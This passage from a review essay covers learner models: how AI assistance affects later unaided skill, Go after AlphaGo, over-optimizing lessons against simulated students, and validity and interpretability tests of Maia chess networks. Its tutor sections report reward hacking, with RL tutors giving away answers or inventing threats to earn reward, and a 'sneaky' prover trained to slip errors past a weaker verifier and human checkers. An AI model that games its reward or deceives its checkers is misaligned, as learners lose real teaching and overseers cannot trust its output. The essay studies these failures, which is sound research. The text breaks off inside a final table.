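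The longest of these experiments compared patent lawyers using a specialized AI tool with patent lawyers using their traditional methods. Autor registered it in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (2025). The effect sizes below for its 133 lawyers come from a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

| Task | With AI, compared with the control group | Later without AI, compared with the control group |
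|---|---|---|
| Othello | 27.3 discs against 21.5 | 0.25 discs more, not significant |
| Fractions (second experiment) | more problems solved | 71% solved against 77% |
| School mathematics, ordinary chatbot | grades 48% higher | grades 17% lower |
| School mathematics, hints | grades higher | no loss |
| Patent drafting, three months | 0.38 standard deviations better | 0.32 standard deviations better |

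AI helped in every row, but the later results range from a loss to a substantial gain, so performance with the tool is a poor guide to what people have learned. In Othello, the players who did best with the assistant tended to do worse without it (correlation −0.31), and the confidence interval implies that people kept at most about a fifth of the assisted advantage. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that predictions based on people's assisted performance at logic puzzles overestimated how well they later did on their own. A learner model trained on assisted work would probably overestimate unassisted performance too.

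The fractions result in the table comes from Liu and colleagues' second experiment. Their first showed a larger gap, 57% versus 74%, but it excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants could pass that test with the AI's help. The second used an unassisted pretest instead. There, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had similar pretest scores, but they chose how to use the AI, so motivation may explain some of the difference between them.

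Other studies found lasting benefits. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with AI did better on an unaided test a day later. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, the law professor Daniel Schwarcz describes an experiment in which students who used AI to synthesize legal materials later applied the rules better without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews more of these mixed results and notes that the studies differ in task, timing and comparison group.

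The effect may also depend on how much people already know. Yao reports that in the patent trial, only the senior lawyers outperformed the control group once the AI was removed. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often broke tasks down, steered the AI and checked its work, while novices more often copied and delegated. People who worked in ways that preserved their understanding also tended to get less done.

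Yao found a similar pattern among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The study inferred AI use from signs such as solving more problems on the first attempt. Among users with no link to elite contests that ban AI, stronger signs of AI use were associated with rating gains about 18 points smaller. Among users on those contests' rosters, the association was weaker and not statistically significant. This is only a correlation, but it gives another reason to model an augmented novice and an augmented expert separately.

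For oversight, the unaided test matters most where the tool is unreliable, because a person needs knowledge that doesn't come from the tool to catch its errors. Yao cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to find a correct solution.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The reference observer also changes over time, partly by learning from machines. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017.

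Memorizing the engines' moves doesn't seem to explain all of the players' improvement. Move quality also rose among the 60% or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and among moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games had left every previously recorded sequence by move 21.

Shin and colleagues also looked at the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves historically new. Their regression implies that before superhuman AI, these novel moves scored on average 0.61 points below other moves on the quality index. Afterwards, novel moves improved more than the others, and the gap narrowed to 0.09 points.

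The timing alone can't prove that engines caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new engines and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Playing style began to change earlier. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures *strategic tension* in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It treats each board as a network of stone groups and disputed areas, with strong links between parts whose likely ownership shifts together when someone adds a stone. Tension is high when many parts of the board depend on each other.

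Tension was fairly stable until 2007, began rising in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its old level. AlphaGo cannot have caused a rise that began eight years before its victory. Cerioli and colleagues point to earlier Go programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. The internet is another possible cause, because Beheim found that openings had been changing faster since it arrived.

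The rise in tension among professionals is consistent with the flat trend in quality before 2016, because tension measures something else. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, since beginners create crowded local fights. The rise among professionals therefore looks like a change of style rather than a general gain in skill. A third measure, Beheim's, tracks the mix of first and second moves. Across 118,348 games since 1600, that mix shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its earlier level.

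A learner model of a professional should specify the period it represents, because what surprises professionals can change as they study engines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* recounts that during its 2016 match, AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play its move 37 at 1 in 10,000, which is a log loss of 13.3 bits. If professionals who have studied engines would now give a similar move a chance of 1 in 100, the loss is 6.6 bits, and a model trained on games from 2015 would greatly overstate how surprising the move is to them.

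The study period also matters. According to *Computers and chess masters*, move quality rose by just over half a percentage point in the first year after the free engine appeared and levelled off at about two points within two years. A one-hour experiment in 2017 would have missed most of what professionals went on to learn.

### Combining several observers

A designer who wants to serve many kinds of people has to combine their scores. The designer can use the mean learning gain, the smallest gain anyone makes, or the share of people whose gain reaches some threshold. Each rule can favour a different lesson.

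| | Lesson A | Lesson B | Lesson C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains, in percentage points | everyone gains 10 | 25% gain 60, the rest 0 | 70% gain 30, the rest lose 10 |
| Mean gain | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Worst case | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Share gaining at least 20 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| Share gaining at least 50 | 0% | 25% | 0% |

Lesson C ranks highest by the mean, lesson A by the worst case, and either C or B by the threshold rule, depending on the threshold. The designer should choose the rule before seeing the scores, because anyone who chooses it afterwards could make any of the three lessons win.

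The mean suits a product for a known population, but it can hide people who end up worse off. Yao reports that in the patent trial, junior lawyers' scores when they later worked without AI were more often either good or poor than the control group's, which suggests that AI helped some of them learn and hindered others.

Scoring by the worst case protects the observers who learn least, but it is easily distorted. If one observer already knows an idea, their gain is zero, which is enough to reject the idea for everybody. Setting a minimum for performance after study, instead of for the gain, avoids this problem. With many observers, the lowest estimate is also likely to be low partly by chance.

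A threshold share suits a community with specialists, and the share can be small if they can teach or act for the others. One specialist may be too few for oversight, because nobody else could check that person's judgement. If 25% of people can learn to follow a machine's strategy, a randomly chosen team of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one of them and a 76% chance of including at least two. The chance of including two would be lower if the team members had similar training and tended to fail on the same ideas.

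## What goes wrong when artifacts are optimized against a learner model

A score can be accurate enough to rank ordinary lessons but become misleading once a machine produces lessons to raise it. *Over-optimization* means continuing to raise a score after the quality it should track has stopped improving or started to fall.

Optimizing artifacts against a learner model can make the model's scores misleading in three ways. A designer who picks the highest-scoring artifact from a large batch will tend to pick one whose score is too high by chance, even if the generator has no access to the scores. A generator that searches widely can produce artifacts unlike anything in the learner model's training data, where nobody has checked the model's accuracy. A generator that trains on the scores can learn to exploit the model's particular quirks.

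### Picking the best of a thousand

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 artifacts. Their true learnability follows a standard normal distribution, so the average is 0 and about two thirds lie between −1 and 1. The learner model's score is the true value plus an independent error with the same distribution.

The highest of 1,000 standard normal values is about 3.24 on average. The scores are more spread out than the true values by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the top score averages about 4.6. If $L$ is the true learnability and $s$ the score, the expected true value is

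$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid s] = s\,\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_L^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

where $\sigma_L^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the true values and the errors. Both are 1 here, so the winner is really worth half its score, or 2.3. That is still far better than picking at random, which gives 0 on average. The harm comes from believing the 4.6.

The gain can disappear if a few errors are very large, for example if 1% of them come from a distribution ten times as wide as before and the rest are unchanged. A language model playing a student could produce errors like this if it already knew a few of the topics, because it would seem to learn them from any lesson.

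| Artifacts to choose from | Winner's true learnability, ordinary errors | Winner's true learnability, 1% very large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.2 |

When a learner model's errors are heavy-tailed, one huge overestimate is enough to give an artifact an extreme score, whereas ordinary errors usually produce one only if the artifact is also highly learnable. A batch of 1,000 artifacts contains about ten with such overestimates, and the highest-scoring artifact is nearly always one of them. It scores about 15 but is little better than average. Searching ten times as many artifacts therefore makes the result worse.

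### Robot motion that becomes too exaggerated

Dragan and Srinivasa encountered over-optimization when generating legible motion for robots. In the earlier two-goal example, the exaggerated reach gave the true goal a probability of 0.98. If a wider swing had a total cost of 14 for the true goal and 22 for the other, that probability would rise to 0.9997. But under the same model, people would find the wider swing only 2% as likely as the direct path, compared with 37% for the exaggerated reach.

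The legibility score only compares the goals with each other, so it doesn't measure how odd the path is. An odd path may lead a real onlooker to suspect a goal that isn't among them.

Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit the cost of the path, which keeps the movement reasonably close to what people expect. In the example, a limit of 2 units above the lowest-cost path would allow the mild exaggeration and rule out the wide swing. In tests with people, legibility improved within the limit. Beyond it, people became less confident about the goal, even though the score kept rising. Researchers have to find that point through experiments with people, because they can't identify it from the score.

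### Teaching policies that worked only in simulation

Education researchers had a similar experience with *teaching policies*, which are rules for choosing a student's next activity. Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) warn in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that simulations can overestimate how well a new policy will work, especially if the same student model is used both to produce the policy and to test it. They propose testing each policy on several student models that make different assumptions.

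The idea followed a failed experiment with software that teaches fractions. The researchers fitted a statistical model called G-SCOPE to earlier students' records, used it to design an adaptive policy, and compared that policy with a fixed curriculum that returned to each topic in turn. Doroudi's *Where's The Reward?* gives the average final test scores out of 16.

| Who took the test | Fixed curriculum | Adaptive policy | Difference |
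|---|---|---|---|
| Students simulated with G-SCOPE | 5.9 | 9.1 | +3.2 |
| Students simulated with Bayesian knowledge tracing | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 |
| Students simulated with deep knowledge tracing | 9.9 | 8.6 | −1.3 |
| Real students | 5.5 | 4.9 | −0.6 |

The difference between the groups of real students was not statistically significant, but it was far from the predicted gain of 3.2 points. The researchers ran the other two simulations only after the trial. If they had run them earlier, the disagreement between the models would have been a warning. Their decision would also have depended on how they combined the models, since the average of the three still favours the adaptive policy by 0.8 points, while judging by the worst result would mean rejecting it.

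For a second experiment, they used the matrix to find a policy that did well across many models. It gave students the quickest problems first and skipped any whose skills they had already mastered. The models predicted an improvement of 0.3 to 2.2 points. In the trial, students on the new policy averaged 7.97 and those on the fixed curriculum averaged 8.12.

This time the models' predictions agreed but were still wrong. All the models estimated how long each problem would take from earlier records, in which students had usually practiced a lot before reaching the problems they finished quickly. When those problems came first, students took much longer on them. The new students also differed from those in the records. The policy had moved outside the training data, and none of the models' predictions reflected this because they all relied on the same assumption about time.

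Policies tuned on a learner model sometimes work. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* reports that its policy compared favourably with two alternatives when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers trained that policy on a simulated learner because training on people would have taken far too many resources.

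The wider record is mixed. Doroudi counted 27 studies that tested a policy learned from student data against an alternative on real students. Fourteen found a significant difference, two found a benefit only for weaker students, two found that the policy beat some alternatives but not others, and nine found no significant difference. Of the 14, nine involved simple memory or concept-learning tasks, which psychologists understand fairly well, and seven compared the policy only with random choice or another learned policy. Optimizing against a learner model seems safest where a good theory of learning already exists.

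### Tutors trained on simulated students

A language model acting as a tutor can adapt much more closely to a learner model than a rule for ordering problems can. In *reinforcement learning*, the tutor writes guidance, a simulated student responds, and training makes highly rewarded guidance more likely. If the reward depends on whether the student then solves the problem, the tutor can get it most easily by giving away the answer.

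*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues. Rewarding the tutor more for immediate success made it reveal more solutions, while stricter teaching requirements led simulated students to solve fewer problems in the short term.

Some simulated students show knowledge their profile lacks. Others, like the models Do and colleagues tested, change their answer after almost any correction. A tutor trained on either kind does not need to diagnose the actual misconception. If a learner model never forgets, reviewing old material seems like a waste of time. *PedagoReLearn* (2026) studies what a simulated tutor learns to do without an explicit model of forgetting, and warns that many adaptive tutors favour short-term performance over meaningful learning.

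The StudentSim project provides some evidence about people. Yang and colleagues took a chess tutor trained on examples and used reinforcement learning to train two further versions. In each round, the tutor saw a position and a real player's mistake and wrote guidance, then a simulated player chose a new move. The reward depended on how much better the new move was according to the chess engine Stockfish. The simulated player was GPT-5.4 for one version and StudentSim for the other. Eight competitive chess players then rated the tutors' guidance without knowing which tutor had written it.

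| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Guidance, out of 5 | Personalization, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

Training with GPT-5.4 as the student slightly improved the rating for guidance but lowered the other two. The drop in accuracy amounts to about three of the 74 ratings and could be chance, but Yang and colleagues also report a markedly higher rate of severe errors. A plausible reason for these errors is that the reward depended only on the move, so an explanation that named a nonexistent threat could earn the full reward if it led the simulated player to the right square.

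The StudentSim version did better on all three ratings, but in addition to using the simulated player, its reward favoured the intended teaching style and penalized guidance that misdescribed the board. These additions correspond closely to personalization and accuracy, where the version had its largest leads, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a more faithful simulated student. Adding the same two checks to the GPT-5.4 reward would have made the comparison fairer.

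The gains from training on StudentSim carried over to experts' opinions of the tutor. Whether they carry over to learning is unknown, because nobody studied chess with any of the three tutors. Many tutoring studies also don't measure outcomes. Of 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured any later outcome for the learner or the task.

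*PEARL* (2026), which trains tutors to teach by asking questions, tries to improve the simulated student by separating what the student understands from how it decides to respond. This should make it harder for a tutor to earn a reward by persuading the student to agree, but testing whether people learn would still require human participants.

### Text written for a weaker checker

In one experiment, optimizing text against a weaker model did help people, at least with checking it. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "legibility" to mean how easily a reader can check a text. A strong language model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the *verifier*, estimated whether each solution was correct.

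The strong model earned a reward when the verifier accepted its solutions, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier with the new solutions, so tricks that had worked became examples of what to reject.

People with limited time then judged the solutions. As training went on, they became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. This shows that writing for a weaker model can make text clearer to people too, but that errors chosen to fool the model can also fool people. A model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than the one trained for clarity, but its solutions were harder to check.

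Retraining the verifier worked partly because every problem had a known answer, so a computer could label each new solution immediately. There is no known answer for whether people can learn from an artifact, so to correct a learner model in the same way, researchers would have to test each new kind of artifact on people. Checking a solution is also different from learning from it, because a reader may correctly accept every line of a proof and still be unable to prove anything similar.

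### How much the remedies help

Using several learner models helps if they make different mistakes. In the example of 1,000 artifacts with ordinary errors, averaging the scores of four models with independent errors would raise the top-scoring artifact's true learnability from 2.3 to 2.9. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.8, as they might for four language models trained on similar text, it would rise only to 2.4. A chess designer would therefore gain more from combining a move-prediction model with a simulated learner than from adding a second language model.

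A *held-out model* is one that the designer keeps out of the optimization and uses only to check the result. If its errors were independent of the optimized model's errors, it would give the winner the correct score of about 2.3 instead of 4.6. With an error correlation of 0.8, it would give about 4.1, and most of the false gain would look real. The check also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a designer who tries 50 generators and keeps the one that scores highest on the held-out model has started optimizing against that model too.

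An *uncertainty penalty* lowers the score of any artifact with an uncertain prediction. One way to measure the uncertainty is by how much the predictions of several models differ. In the first fractions experiment, the three predicted differences averaged +0.8 with a standard deviation of 2.3, so subtracting one standard deviation would have turned a recommendation into a rejection. In the second experiment, the penalty would have been much less useful, because the models' predictions mostly favored the new policy.

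The uncertainty penalty also has to vary between artifacts. If every score is equally uncertain, the penalty lowers them all equally and the same artifact wins. The penalty helps most when errors are heavy-tailed. If it picked out the 1% of artifacts with very large errors, it would restore nearly all of the lost gain, raising the winner's true learnability from 0.2 back to about 2.3.

Limits on optimization can work even when nobody knows where the model's errors are. In the table, choosing from 100 artifacts gives a better result than choosing from 1,000 if some errors are very large. A limit on how far an artifact may depart from familiar ones, like the one on robot motion, keeps the search where the model has some support in data. But it also rules out unfamiliar ideas, which are often the reason for using a machine. This kind of limit therefore suits worked examples in a fractions course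 better than new chess strategies.

Human trials are the only remedy that doesn't depend on some model being right, and they don't have to cover every artifact. If a designer tested the 20 highest-scoring artifacts out of 1,000 on people and could measure their learnability exactly, the best would have a learnability of about 3.1, compared with 3.2 if all 1,000 were tested. Trials also catch very large scoring errors. In the heavy-tailed example, such errors would put about four artifacts in the top 20, and the other 16 would still include good candidates.

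Real trials are noisy, so the best result among 20 will again be partly due to luck. A second trial of the winner with new participants gives a fairer estimate. The trials also have to continue as long as the generator keeps training, because each round of training can produce artifacts that the previous trial didn't cover. The trial results can then be added to the learner model's training data. For a generator that makes thousands of artifacts, it is probably most sensible to use dissimilar models for the shortlist and regular human trials for the final choice.

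### Learning from real outcomes instead

A system with enough students can learn a teaching policy from their results without simulating them. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues did this in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025), using online science courses run by the CK-12 Foundation, a US non-profit. When a student answered a question wrongly, the software showed one of several forms of help, such as a hint or a definition, and the student tried again. The researchers used data from a million students to estimate the effects of about 43,000 pieces of help, then chose the best one for each question.

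In a live test of 166,000 practice sessions, students who received the chosen help did significantly better than students who received randomly selected help. Personalizing the choice seemed to add little, because the effects rarely differed enough between students to matter. No single type of help was best for every question, so a rule like "always give a hint" would have missed much of the benefit.

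These policies can still optimize the wrong outcome, even though they can't exploit a simulated student's quirks. Schmucker and colleagues found that the help that most improved students' second attempt at a question wasn't always the best for later questions. They chose the training objective separately for each question, to balance immediate success against performance in the rest of the session. The later questions came from the same practice session, so we can infer little from the results about what students remembered a month later.

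In *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026) also avoid simulated students, because a policy may overfit the model behind them. Their method learns from past records how hard the next problem should be. The reward is zero for a wrong answer, and for a correct answer it is the difference in difficulty between that problem and the easiest one available. Girard and colleagues acknowledge that this reward doesn't directly measure learning.

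For the same student, with a proficiency of 0 on the scale used, the reward is highest when the chance of success is about 73% in one dataset and about 47% in another. The recommendation changes only because the easiest problem in the first dataset is much easier, so every correct answer there is worth more and the student loses more by failing.

It is better to optimize for performance on a later test taken without help. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month online course in which students given problems adapted to them did better on the final exam than students who worked through a fixed sequence. Adak and colleagues note that the students took this exam without assistance. The reported benefit was equivalent to six to nine months of extra schooling, but Angel Chung, who invented the tutor, called that conversion imperfect, so the result is stronger evidence that adapting the problems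 helped than of how much it helped.

Learning from outcomes takes a lot of data. Schmucker and colleagues had about 550 records for each piece of help. An earlier experiment they describe averaged 6.5, and its learned policy was only slightly better than random choice. Long sequences need even more data. Doroudi points out that evaluating a sequence of 20 two-way choices by reweighting past records can require more than $2^{20}$ students, or about a million, because so few of them will have followed the same sequence. Someone also has to decide which people will be the first to try a strategy that nobody has practised yet.

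## Testing whether a learner model is a valid substitute for people

Designers usually check a learner model against existing records, such as old chess games or exam answers. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding Over-Practice Steps* (2025) cites a literature review by Käser and Alexandron that calls the lack of systematic validity studies a major problem in research with simulated learners. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) reports that hardly any work thoroughly compares simulated students with real ones.

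### Six tests

There are six tests for a learner model, each closer than the last to what scoring an artifact requires. A model that passes one may fail the next.

| Test | What the model has to match | A model that passes but fails the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The choice people make most often | Gives the most popular move a probability of 100% |
| Spread of choices | How often people make likely and unlikely choices | Spreads its errors over 20 moves when people all make the same one |
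| Errors | Which mistakes people make | Makes a novice's mistakes while retaining knowledge a novice may lack |
| Knowledge | What people know and misunderstand | Has the right misconception but drops it after any correction |
| Change after instruction | How much people improve on average | Predicts the same improvement from every lesson |
| Ranking of artifacts | Which artifacts teach people the most | (final test) |

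A model's probabilities can match people's choices on average without identifying the mistake people usually make. Suppose 60% of players find the sound move in a position and the other 40% all make the same tempting capture. A model gives the sound move a probability of 60% and each of 20 wrong moves, including the capture, 2%. These probabilities look correct when grouped by size, because people play those 20 moves an average of 2% of the time. But a lesson based on them would miss the one mistake worth correcting. The simulated mathematics classes were similarly weak, tracking how hard questions were but doing poorly at picking the most popular wrong answer.

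*Modeling the Centaur* (2024) checked Maia for biases that cause people to overlook good moves. Like people, Maia favoured captures and checks, and it was less likely than Leela to play on the edges of the board. People also tend to overlook retreats, but Maia was no less likely than Leela to move backward. A score based on Maia might therefore undervalue a lesson on retreats, because Maia would already find ones that people miss.

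The language models that Do and colleagues tested failed the fifth test because almost any feedback made them switch to the correct answer. Adak and colleagues report that comparisons with real students have found gaps in how simulated students learn, and that teachers find the simulated students unrealistically attentive. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing StudentSim's response to guidance with a real student's would require a controlled study in which both receive the same guidance.

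Bayesian knowledge tracing can pass the fifth test and fail the sixth, because it may predict the average improvement correctly while giving every lesson on a skill the same score.

A model doesn't need to pass the first five tests to pass the last one. In the puzzle game Lily's Garden, an agent's best runs predicted how hard people would find a level even though the agent wasn't trained to play like a person. If a model ranks artifacts correctly, it doesn't need to resemble a person in other ways. The first five tests mainly help find out why a ranking is wrong, and most of them take far fewer resources to run than the last.

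### Why accuracy has a cap

People with the same rating choose different moves in the same position. If 45% of 1500-rated players choose one move, 30% another and 25% a third, a model that receives only the position and the rating can't be right more than 45% of the time. The maximum accuracy on a whole test set is the average share of the most popular move in each position. Similarly, the lowest possible log loss in this position is 1.54 bits, which a model reaches by predicting exactly these percentages.

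Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, estimate such limits with a lookup table. For each case that many people have faced, the table predicts whatever response gives the lowest error, which for chess moves would be the most common one. They then compare a model's error $E$ with that of the table and of a naive rule such as random guessing:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{naive}}-E_{\text{table}}}.$$

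Random guessing among 30 moves is wrong about 97% of the time, and Maia-3 about 43%. If a lookup table were wrong 35% of the time (an invented figure), Maia-3 would be 87% complete. In the economic data that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, a leading theory of how people value gambles was 95% complete despite a mean squared error of 67. The best model of how people try to produce random sequences was only 24% complete.

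A very flexible model can score well on completeness without explaining much. *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a companion measure, *restrictiveness*, which tests how well the model can fit made-up data. A learner model that could fit any pattern of answers equally well should get less credit for fitting the real ones.

The table has to predict the choices of people it hasn't counted. Suppose players are equally likely to choose either of two moves, so the true cap is 50%. If only four players face the position, the more popular move's share will average 69%, because one move usually gets ahead by chance. Testing the table on other players removes this bias. But with few players, the table sometimes predicts a move that isn't the most popular overall, which can make the estimate too low.

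Chess has suitable data, since McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found positions that hundreds of people had faced. Many of these positions probably come from memorized openings, so the cap may be lower for positions that occur only once.

The cap also depends on the model's inputs and the test positions. Including earlier moves in the input raised the accuracy of a small Maia-3 model, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues gained several points by training models on individual players. Some of the apparent randomness among 1500-rated players therefore reflects consistent differences between individuals. Monroe and colleagues note that moves made under time pressure are noisier, so excluding them from the test set, as they do, raises the cap.

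A lookup table doesn't work for a student's sequence of answers, because hardly any two students have the same history. In *Towards a model-free estimate of the limits to student modeling accuracy*, Chen, West and Zilles (2018) instead found the success probabilities that best fit all of each student's answers, assuming only that practice never makes a student less likely to succeed. For the answers wrong, right, wrong, right, the best fit is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. This gives a generous estimate of the limit on a model's accuracy, because it uses answers that a real model would not have seen yet.

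### What Maia-2 retains when it plays like a novice

A model could reach the accuracy cap and still differ from people internally. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) investigated this with Maia-2 in *Playing Dumb*. When a low rating setting makes Maia-2 blunder, the network might have failed to detect the threat on the board, or detected it without using it to choose a move.

The researchers collected 1.15 million chess positions in which Maia-2 blundered at its lowest rating setting but chose the best move at some higher setting and every setting above it. They also defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board alone. Most concern whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others include forks, pins and open files.

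*Probes*, simple classifiers trained for each concept, predicted from the network's internal numbers whether the concept was present. Half of the positions contained the concept, so guessing would have been 50% accurate. The probes averaged 96% accuracy at every rating setting, and a typical concept's accuracy varied by about 0.6 percentage points between settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network represents the concepts in nearly the same form across settings.

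The researchers then tested whether this information was enough to find better moves. They retrained only the network's output layer, which turns the internal numbers into move predictions and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They did this separately for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions. In another experiment, they left the parameters unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the concept. The table shows how often each version chose the best move in new positions.

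| Rating setting | Original Maia-2 | Amplified features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Amplifying random features instead raised accuracy in the lowest band only to 16.3%. The output layer also didn't need training at the low settings, since it still reached 80.0% at the lowest setting when Jiao and colleagues trained it only at the highest. They conclude that the rating mainly changes how Maia-2 uses the information it has encoded.

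The experiment supports that conclusion, but the jump from 14.4% to 82.8% overstates the hidden ability. The starting figure is low partly because the researchers chose positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at its lowest setting. They also sorted the training positions by concept and kept only those in which the best move deals with that concept. An output layer trained on threats to a given square could therefore learn to respond to that threat every time, without learning when to ignore it. When the researchers tried these layers on positions for other concepts, accuracy fell below the original model's in every band except the lowest. The model contained the information needed for the better move, but the researchers had already identified which threat mattered by sorting the positions.

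A simulated novice that plays like a beginner may know more than a beginner does, which is a problem for using Maia-2 as a student agent. If retraining one layer is enough to recover most of the best moves, the agent could seem to learn a lesson about undefended pieces from very little study because it already had most of what it needed. A beginner who doesn't notice undefended pieces would need more study.

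Real beginners may also know more than they use. Many can say which pieces are under attack when someone asks, but forget to look during a game. The probes can't show whether Maia-2 resembles them, because no people were tested. Researchers could show positions to players rated 1100 for a few seconds and ask which pieces lack enough defenders. Maia-2's retained knowledge would be realistic if the players were nearly always right, but not if they were right only 60% of the time.

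A successful probe shows that a classifier can extract information from the network, but not that the network uses it, so the retraining and amplification experiments were necessary. Some of the stability also follows from Maia-2's design, because its first stage processes the board without receiving a rating. The rating can affect only what later layers do with the result. All 172 concepts describe the current board, and Jiao and colleagues say their method doesn't measure planning over several moves, where novices and experts may differ more.

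### Deeper computation in Maia-3

*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines which parts of a 23-million-parameter Maia-3 network affect its choice of move. The network has eight layers, each with 16 *attention heads*, components that pass information between squares of the board. Litman removed the heads one at a time, at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the network's raw score for a move changed. He then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by the size of these changes, to find the typical depth at which the heads influence the move.

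If removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.6 and removing one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2, the average depth weighted by these changes is 2.75. If a higher rating raises the layer 5 change to 0.8 and the layer 2 change stays the same, the average depth rises to 3.71.

Maia-3 shows this pattern for forks that attack the king and queen. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth rose at each of the 18 steps, by a total of 0.88 layers for knight forks and just over half a layer for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. One head in an early layer kept a roughly constant influence, while the influence of two deeper heads on knight forks grew four- to eightfold.

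The model's growing confidence in the fork doesn't explain the shift, because the computation also moved deeper for blunders, which become less likely as the rating rises. A second measure, which removed no heads, gave similar results.

The Maia-2 and Maia-3 results are compatible. In Maia-2, basic facts about the board remain available at every rating, and in Maia-3, a higher rating gives more influence to later and apparently more specialized computations. This combined account is only plausible, because the studies used different networks and methods. Litman also notes that human experts plan further ahead than beginners, but the comparison with network depth is loose, because depth isn't the number of moves considered. Puzzles with a forced mate in three moves shifted no further than those with a mate in one.

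### Accurate predictions and poor teaching decisions

*From Predictive Models to Instructional Policies* (Rollinson and Brunskill, 2015) tested whether models that predict students' answers equally well also lead to the same teaching decisions. It compared Bayesian knowledge tracing with two simpler models, using algebra records from 3,292 students covering 505 skills. The additive factor model predicts success from the amount of practice, and the performance factor model counts past successes and failures separately.

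They turned each model into a rule for when a student should stop practising a skill. Practice ends when the model gives at least a 95% probability that one more question would change the predicted chance of success by less than one percentage point. The rule therefore stops practice both for students who have mastered the skill and for students who are not improving.

| Model | Average prediction error | Skills with no practice at all |
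|---|---|---|
| Bayesian knowledge tracing | 0.358 | 6% |
| Performance factor model | 0.367 | 26% |
| Additive factor model | 0.370 | 59% |

The models' prediction errors are almost the same, but the additive model would give no practice on most skills. Across all skills, the amounts of practice recommended by the Bayesian and additive models were essentially uncorrelated (−0.06). For one graph-plotting skill, the Bayesian model recommended 7 questions on average and the performance factor model about 21.

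One cause is that the models' learning curves level off at different values. The Bayesian model's predictions level off at the guess rate or at one minus the slip rate, often within a few questions, while the other two models' predictions can level off only at 0% or 100%. Since real students never become perfect, fitting those two models to data produces slow learning rates, so each extra question appears to make little difference.

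The experiment doesn't show which rule teaches best. Rollinson and Brunskill suggest having students stop after different numbers of questions and comparing tests taken before and after. They point out that this would take many students and could harm some of them.

González-Brenes and Huang make a stronger case against judging models by prediction alone in *Your model is predictive* (2015). They took records from a commercial mathematics tutor and kept only skills for which a fitted model showed no benefit from practice. That model had an AUC of 0.85, normally considered very good, but it was useless for deciding when students should stop practicing because it would give them endless practice on hard skills and none on easy ones.

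The high AUC came entirely from differences in difficulty between skills. Suppose half the questions test a skill that students get right 95% of the time and half test one they get right 20% of the time. A model that predicts answers from the skill alone, with no information about the student, would have an AUC of 0.88.

González-Brenes and Huang propose measuring how many questions a student would receive (effort) and what share of later questions the student answers correctly (outcome). They used these measures to compare two ways of dividing the same course into skills.

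| Division of the course | AUC | Questions per student | Later questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
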